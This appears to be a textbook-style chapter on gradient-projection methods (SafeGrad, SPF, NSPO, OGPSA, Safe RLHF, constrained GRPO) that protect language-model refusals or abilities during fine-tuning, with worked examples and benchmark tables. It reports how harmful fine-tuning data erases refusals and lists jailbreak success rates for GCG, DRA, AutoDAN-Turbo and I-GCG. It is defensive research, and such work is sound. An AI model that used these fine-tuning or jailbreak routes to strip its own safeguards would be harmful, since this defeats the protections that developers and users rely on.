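A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt and the text written so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and a complete response is a trajectory. One-sided projection works as before, but the safety gradient needs a different source. A warehouse robot's designer can count close passes with a sensor, whereas a language model's developer has to estimate safety from example prompts with approved answers or from a second model that scores responses.

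Developers usually train a language model to refuse dangerous requests before they release it, and many then let customers train it further on their own data. This further training, called fine-tuning, can erase the refusals. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, undid its safety training.

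### Copying answers and learning from scores

Language-model training uses two kinds of gradient. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a fixed response y to a prompt x and makes that response more likely:

g = E[∇_θ log π_θ(y | x)], averaged over the examples in the data.

Only reinforcement learning uses the policy gradient. The model writes its own responses, and the algorithm weights each one by its advantage.

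Gradient projection uses the same formula in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the safety objective it protects differs. In supervised fine-tuning, the objective is usually the probability of some stored refusals, so a step can leave it unchanged while making the model more willing to answer other dangerous questions. In reinforcement learning, the objective is the average score of the model's own responses to the training prompts.

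### Projecting a customer's updates

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, consider a company that fine-tunes a model for a customer whose data may include harmful examples. The company also has a small trusted set of harmful prompts with safe answers. Each training step works as follows:

1. The algorithm computes the task gradient g on a batch of the customer's examples.
2. It computes the safety gradient s on a batch of trusted examples.
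3. If g·s < 0, it projects g against s to get g⁺. Otherwise g⁺ = g.
4. It updates the model along x = g⁺ + ρs, where ρ is a fixed weight, normally 1.

In the running example, x = (1.5, 1.5) + (−1, 1) = (0.5, 2.5), with a predicted task gain of 3.5 and a predicted safety gain of 2. The added safety term lets SafeGrad repair damage to safety, which projection alone cannot do when the gradients conflict. The term also reduces the task gain, and with ρ above 4.5 the step would harm the task. Since g⁺ = g + 0.5s here, the update equals g + 1.5s. SafeGrad is therefore a weighted sum of the two gradients, with more weight on safety when they conflict.

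The safety gradient comes from the KL divergence between the original model and the current one on the trusted prompts. The divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so it carries more information than the wording of one refusal. Before training starts, the two models are identical and the gradient of the divergence is zero, so the first step is unrestricted and protection begins only after the model has changed.

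Yi and colleagues tested three models: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The customer's data had 1,000 examples, of which 5 to 25 per cent were harmful, and the trusted set had 100. The harmful score is the percentage of responses to 1,000 harmful test prompts that a classifier, Llama Guard 3, flagged as unsafe. The table shows Gemma's results when the customer's task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews. SafeInstr, a rival method, mixes trusted examples into the customer's data.

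| Harmful share of data | Harmful score, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful score, SafeInstr | Harmful score, SafeGrad | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 10% | 51.0 | 16.7 | 3.9 | 94.2 | 93.6 |
| 15% | 53.0 | 24.2 | 4.3 | 94.5 | 93.9 |
| 20% | 54.1 | 32.7 | 4.4 | 94.4 | 93.5 |
| 25% | 53.8 | 37.5 | 4.2 | 94.0 | 93.9 |

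SafeGrad's harmful score hardly rose as the share of harmful data increased, and its accuracy was less than 1 point below that of ordinary fine-tuning. Averaged over the five shares, its harmful score was 2.9 on Llama and 5.8 on Qwen, compared with 53.1 and 45.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. On the school mathematics task, Gemma's accuracy was 66.2 per cent with SafeGrad and 60.0 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning.

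Projection accounts for only part of SafeGrad's safety benefit. With 20 per cent harmful data, SafeGrad had a harmful score of 11.7 when it learned from the stored refusals and 4.4 when it used the KL divergence. With only 10 trusted examples, the scores were 31.5 and 4.6. Both versions project the task gradient, so these runs do not show how well the KL divergence would work alone. Using the KL divergence also takes more GPU resources, because the original model has to process the trusted prompts as well. Yi and colleagues measured 27.7 gigabyte-hours of GPU memory use, nearly four times the 7.3 of ordinary fine-tuning.

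A later method, *NeuronGuard* (2026), randomly chooses which of two conflicting gradients to project, so that neither objective has lasting priority. This makes the protection unreliable when the conflict is strong. For example, suppose the safety gradient is (−2, −0.5) and the algorithm projects it instead of g = (2, 1). Adding g and the projected safety gradient with equal weight gives the update (2, 1) + (−0.2, 0.4) = (1.8, 1.4), which lowers predicted safety by 4.3.

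### How a slight conflict can erase refusals

Yi and colleagues measured angles close to 90 degrees between the task and safety gradients, although they describe the conflict as severe. The cosine of the angle was 0.02 with clean data, −0.05 (93 degrees) with 25 per cent harmful data and −0.16 (99 degrees) with only harmful data. At 93 degrees, projection removes a component 5 per cent as long as g and reduces the predicted task gain by 0.25 per cent. This is consistent with the small loss of accuracy, but it raises the question of how such a small correction can preserve the refusals.

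One possible explanation is that the harmful component adds up over many steps while the rest largely cancels. Suppose fine-tuning takes 1,000 steps of length 1, each with a component of 0.05 against safety, and the other components point in random directions. The random parts would move the model a net distance of about 32, while the steady part would move it 50 in the harmful direction. Projection would remove the steady part while barely changing each step. Real task gradients are not random, so this example only shows that a small, persistent conflict can matter. Sampling noise also pulls measured cosines towards zero, so the true conflict may be stronger than measured.

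### Safety gradients with few directions

In January 2026, Zhang, Ma and colleagues reported a step-by-step comparison of gradients on Llama 3.1 8B. Gradients from harmful data strongly opposed the safety gradient, and those from mathematics and code also opposed it more often than not. The cosines for these harmless tasks fluctuated around zero, so an average can be close to zero, like the cosine of 0.02 for clean data, even when many steps conflict with safety.

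The change in behaviour was consistent with this. Before fine-tuning, Llama complied with 1.5 per cent of a set of harmful instructions. It complied with 7.6 per cent after five passes through a set of mathematics problems, and with 28.5 per cent after five passes through database code.

Zhang and colleagues also examined the structure of the gradients. A network's parameters are stored in matrices, and the gradient for each matrix is itself a matrix. Singular value decomposition decomposes this gradient into a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. If a few patterns account for nearly all of the gradient's squared length, the gradient is approximately low-rank.

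| Share of squared length in the ten strongest patterns | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 45% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 48% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90% | 32% | 40% |

The main directions of the safety gradient from a single example also mostly matched those from a full batch, with an overlap above 0.8, where 1 means complete agreement.

The examples may partly explain this pattern. Refusals are short and similar, whereas solutions to mathematics problems are longer and more varied. Gradients computed from near-identical sentences would span few directions even if safety more broadly involved many. Researchers also disagree about whether safety has its own subspace, and one fine-tuning case study is titled *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025).

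The method that Zhang and colleagues built on their findings is safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF). It computes the safety gradient from one example, a refusal to explain how to bypass safety checks. If g·s ≥ 0, it leaves the task gradient alone. Otherwise it finds the k strongest patterns in each safety matrix, takes the column directions that they use as a matrix U, and removes everything in the task matrix G along those directions:

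G_new = G − UUᵀG.

SPF removes more of the task gradient than one-sided projection. Suppose one block of the task gradient has rows (3, −2) and (1, 4), and the safety gradient has rows (−1, −1) and (0, 0). Their inner product is −3 + 2 = −1. One-sided projection changes the first row to (2.5, −2.5) and keeps 98 per cent of the block's squared length. SPF sets the whole first row to zero and keeps 57 per cent, even though the −2 in that row helps safety.

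The loss is much smaller in a real network. With k = 10 and a matrix of 4,096 rows, SPF removes 10 of 4,096 directions, and by a convergence theorem this slows training by a factor of 4,096/4,086, or about 0.2 per cent. The proof assumes that the safety directions are random relative to the task gradient, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the two tend to conflict.

Zhang and colleagues also bound how much the safety loss can rise in each step, but their bound uses only the curvature term described earlier and leaves out the weaker patterns. If the ten strongest patterns account for 85 per cent of the gradient's squared length, the remainder still has 39 per cent of the full gradient's length, and a step can still oppose it.

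In the experiments, SPF protected refusals very well. The table shows Llama's rate of compliance with harmful instructions after five passes through each dataset.

| Fine-tuning data | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | SPF | Task score, ordinary | Task score, SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1.5% | 95.5% | 1.9% | No separate task | No separate task |
| Mathematics | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 84.9 | 84.7 |
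| Code | 1.5% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 98.3 | 98.0 |

Mistral became safer than it had been at the start, complying with 1.8 per cent of harmful instructions after mathematics training with SPF, down from 23.6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute such improvements to the steps where the gradients agree, which SPF leaves in place. The model may also have become more likely to refuse in general. The task and general-knowledge scores held up, but they do not measure whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

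On a mixture of mathematics and harmful data, SPF took 1.61 GPU-hours, 28 per cent more than the 1.26 for ordinary fine-tuning. Compliance with harmful instructions fell from 97.4 per cent to zero, while the mathematics score fell from 84.9 to 84.7. Removing between 10 and 20 directions worked best. Removing 100 or 1,000 took longer and noticeably lowered the mathematics score.

SafeGrad and SPF both pass the corrected gradient to AdamW, a variant of Adam, which can change its direction so that the update harms safety. Their results are therefore evidence that the whole procedure works, but they don't show that each step stayed perpendicular to the safety gradient.

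### Restricting safety training to protect abilities

Safety training can make a model worse at mathematics or following instructions, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Several methods reverse the roles of the two gradients, projecting the safety gradient so that safety training leaves the model's general abilities intact.

Null-space constrained policy optimisation (NSPO) applies gradient projection to reinforcement learning. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) starts from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm that needs no critic. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and scores them. It then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If three of four responses are safe (score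 1) and one is harmful (score 0), the advantages are +0.58 for each safe response and −1.73 for the harmful one.

NSPO builds a projection matrix for each weight matrix W before training:

1. It runs the original model on 1,000 general examples covering common sense, mathematics and code.
2. It records the vectors that enter W and makes them the columns of a matrix K.
3. It computes KKᵀ, which has a manageable size however many tokens the examples contain.
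4. It finds the eigenvectors of KKᵀ. The eigenvalue of each one is the sum of the squared components of the recorded vectors in that direction.
5. It discards the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 0.0005, because general tasks use those directions, and collects the rest in a matrix Û.
6. It forms P = ÛÛᵀ and, during training, multiplies every safety gradient for W by P on the right.

For example, suppose W has two inputs and one output, and the recorded vectors are (1, 1) and (2, 2). Then every entry of KKᵀ is 5, and the eigenvalues are 10 and 0. The unused direction is (1, −1), so

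P = ½ [1, −1; −1, 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. A safety gradient of (3, 1) becomes (1, −1). Adding any multiple of this to W leaves the output for (1, 1) and (2, 2) exactly as it was, but changes the output for an input such as (1, 0). In this example NSPO keeps a fifth of the gradient's squared length.

NSPO's protection is stronger than ordinary gradient projection's because it holds for steps of any length. If the first layer gives the same outputs for the recorded examples, the second layer receives the same inputs, and so on through the network. This argument is exact only if the discarded directions include every direction the examples use, NSPO projects every matrix that training changes, and the optimiser does not alter the projected step. It also covers only the recorded examples. When Niu and colleagues recorded more examples, the model kept more of its general abilities,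 but its safety improved less because fewer directions remained free.

Niu and colleagues prove that the projected step still improves safety to first order or leaves it unchanged. They trained on about 11,000 prompts from a public safety dataset and used Llama Guard 4 to score the responses. The table's first three rows give the percentage of harmful responses, and the others give scores for general ability.

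| Test | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after | Qwen2.5 7B before | Qwen2.5 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 7.5 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| SORRY-Bench (44 kinds of unsafe request) | 34.2 | 16.8 | 41.9 | 19.5 |
| ALERT (adversarial requests) | 3.8 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 0.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.8 | 63.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
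| MATH (competition mathematics) | 27.6 | 27.1 | 74.8 | 75.1 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |

The GSM8K scores are weak evidence of general protection because the same dataset supplied examples for the projection matrix. The MMLU and MATH scores, which barely changed, are more informative.

Without its usual KL penalty, GRPO made the models safe but damaged their general abilities. Adding the penalty preserved those abilities but lost much of the safety gain. NSPO, which replaces the penalty with the projection, preserved both. On Llama, a training step took 84.8 seconds with NSPO, compared with 81.2 for GRPO without the penalty and 108.5 with it.

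*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), applies a similar idea to supervised fine-tuning and to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without sampling new ones. Neither training method uses a policy gradient. The paper's method, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), computes gradients on small sets of general examples and removes from the safety gradient any components that lie along them. It recalculates these reference gradients every few steps because they go out of date as the model changes.

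Like Uchibe and Doya's projection, OGPSA projects even when the gradients agree. With g = (2, 1) and s = (1, 1), it would change the safety gradient to (−0.2, 0.4) and reduce the predicted safety gain from 2 to 0.2.

Sun and colleagues report that OGPSA raised the average gain from supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO from 34.0 to 42.7 per cent on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 19.7 to 33.0 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. These figures average the percentage changes on ten benchmarks, so a benchmark with a very low original score can dominate them. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, Qwen scored 3.3 per cent originally, 0.5 after ordinary safety training and 3.0 with OGPSA. This 2.5-point difference accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points by which Qwen's average rose. On Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole rise.

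Ordinary safety training cut Qwen's score for following instructions from 64.3 to 51.9, while OGPSA kept it at 64.0 with similar safety scores. Llama's score fell from 67.3 to 57.7 with OGPSA and to 43.3 with ordinary training, but its safety score on a set of real user conversations was lower with OGPSA, at 45.8 compared with 59.4. In a separate test of training time, supervised training took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and 1 hour 49 minutes without it.

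Protecting a model's abilities can also weaken its safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026), which projects the safety gradient within GRPO to protect reasoning, acknowledges that projection can remove much of the safety signal when the two objectives conflict severely.

None of these methods protects a model's safety when someone later trains it on another task, however carefully the developer trained its refusals. NSPO's matrix restricts updates only during the safety stage, and OGPSA stops when that stage ends. A developer who wants to protect abilities during safety training and refusals during later fine-tuning needs a separate restriction in each stage.

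### Safe RLHF and constrained GRPO

Before projection became common in this field, researchers used Lagrangian methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses and a reward model learns their preferences. *Safe RLHF* (2023) extends this by training two models from such comparisons, a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm. It then solves the usual constrained problem, maximizing the average of r while keeping the average of c within a limit d, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes.

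The algorithm alternates between updating the language model with PPO and adjusting the penalty weight ν based on a moving average of recent costs. It divides the combined update by 1 + ν so that increasing ν does not make the steps larger. When ν = 9, the cost gets 90 per cent of the weight and helpfulness gets 10 per cent.

An early application, *BeaverTails* (2023), used this approach on Alpaca 7B and found lower costs on adversarial prompts, as measured by a fixed cost model. Like other Lagrangian methods, Safe RLHF can exceed its limit on average cost while the weight on cost is still adapting, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists successors including HC-RLHF, which replaces this limit with a high-confidence guarantee, and SafeDPO, which solves the constrained problem with supervised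 learning.

In NSPO's experiments on Llama 3 8B, Safe RLHF raised the share of harmful responses on HarmBench from 7.5 to 41.3 per cent and lowered the GSM8K score from 75.4 to 51.7. But Niu and colleagues ran Safe RLHF with its published settings on a model that already refused most harmful requests, so the results may reflect a poor fit between settings and model more than a weakness of Lagrangian training.

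When a cost limit is added to GRPO, normalization can cancel the effect of the penalty weight ν. In the earlier group of three safe responses and one harmful one, if the algorithm subtracts 1 + ν from the harmful response's score, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels this factor. The advantages are +0.58 for the safe responses and −1.73 for the harmful one whatever the value of ν, so ν can rise indefinitely without changing the update. The weight has an effect only in groups where task reward and harm both vary.

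*Safety as a Budget* (2026) reports this failure in models that process images and text. The penalty weight rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without changing the policy, and 10.2 per cent of responses to new test prompts were harmful, compared with 8.9 per cent for standard GRPO. In a second failure, the scorer overstated the rate of refusals by 0.16, so the weight against excessive refusal rose to between 1.5 and 3.0, although the true rate of excessive refusal was 2 per cent. A scorer that ranks responses correctly is good enough for computing GRPO's advantages, but setting the penalty weight also requires the average score to be accurate.

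In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis and de Schaetzen (2026) trace the difficulty with normalisation to combining reward and cost before normalising them. All the signals then share one standard deviation, so changing the weight on one constraint also changes the influence of the reward and the other constraints. Their method satisfied its constraints better in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, with equal or better task performance. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot-control models inside a learned simulation, builds on this work and normalises reward and cost separately before combining them, so that a larger penalty weight discourages harm more strongly.

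### From sampled prompts to new ones

A safety gradient is computed from only a few prompts, so these methods are useful only if the protection extends to others. SafeGrad's test of this is fairly easy because its 1,000 test prompts, though new to the model, came from BeaverTails, the same large collection of harmful questions that supplied the trusted examples and the harmful training data.

In the SPF experiments, a single refusal example protected the model against a separate set of harmful instructions. A refusal from one category of harm, such as declining to explain how to crack a wireless password, gave nearly complete protection within that category but did not always protect against the others. General refusals worked across all the categories tested, and three different ones gave nearly the same results.

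Zhang and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned on code against nine types of attack, from plain requests to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded for three automated jailbreaks.

| Jailbreak and model | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 58.8 | 5.2 |
| DRA, Llama 3.1 8B | 73.5 | 100 | 17.6 |
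| AutoDAN-Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 100 | 12.9 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Mistral 7B | 96.9 | 100 | 33.6 |

SPF made all of these attacks less successful than they were against the original model, but a third of the AutoDAN-Turbo attacks on Mistral still worked.

Safety training under NSPO also transferred unevenly. The models gave almost no harmful responses on HarmBench, which was not in their training data, but responded harmfully to 17 to 20 per cent of the requests in SORRY-Bench. Sun and colleagues tested OGPSA on Qwen against I-GCG, a jailbreak that automatically searches for effective wording. The attack succeeded 24 per cent of the time after DPO with OGPSA, compared with 54 per cent after ordinary DPO. Sun and colleagues call this an initial stress test and say that attacks over several turns still need study.

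The safety tests of SafeGrad, SPF, NSPO and OGPSA score written responses, so they do not measure what happens when a model acts through tools. An agent with access to a company's files could delete the wrong folder while carrying out a harmless request. The agent would have no reason to refuse, and a safety gradient computed from refusals would give little direct information about which commands to avoid. Testing whether the protection transfers to agents would require measuring harmful actions before and after fine-tuning, with and without the projection.
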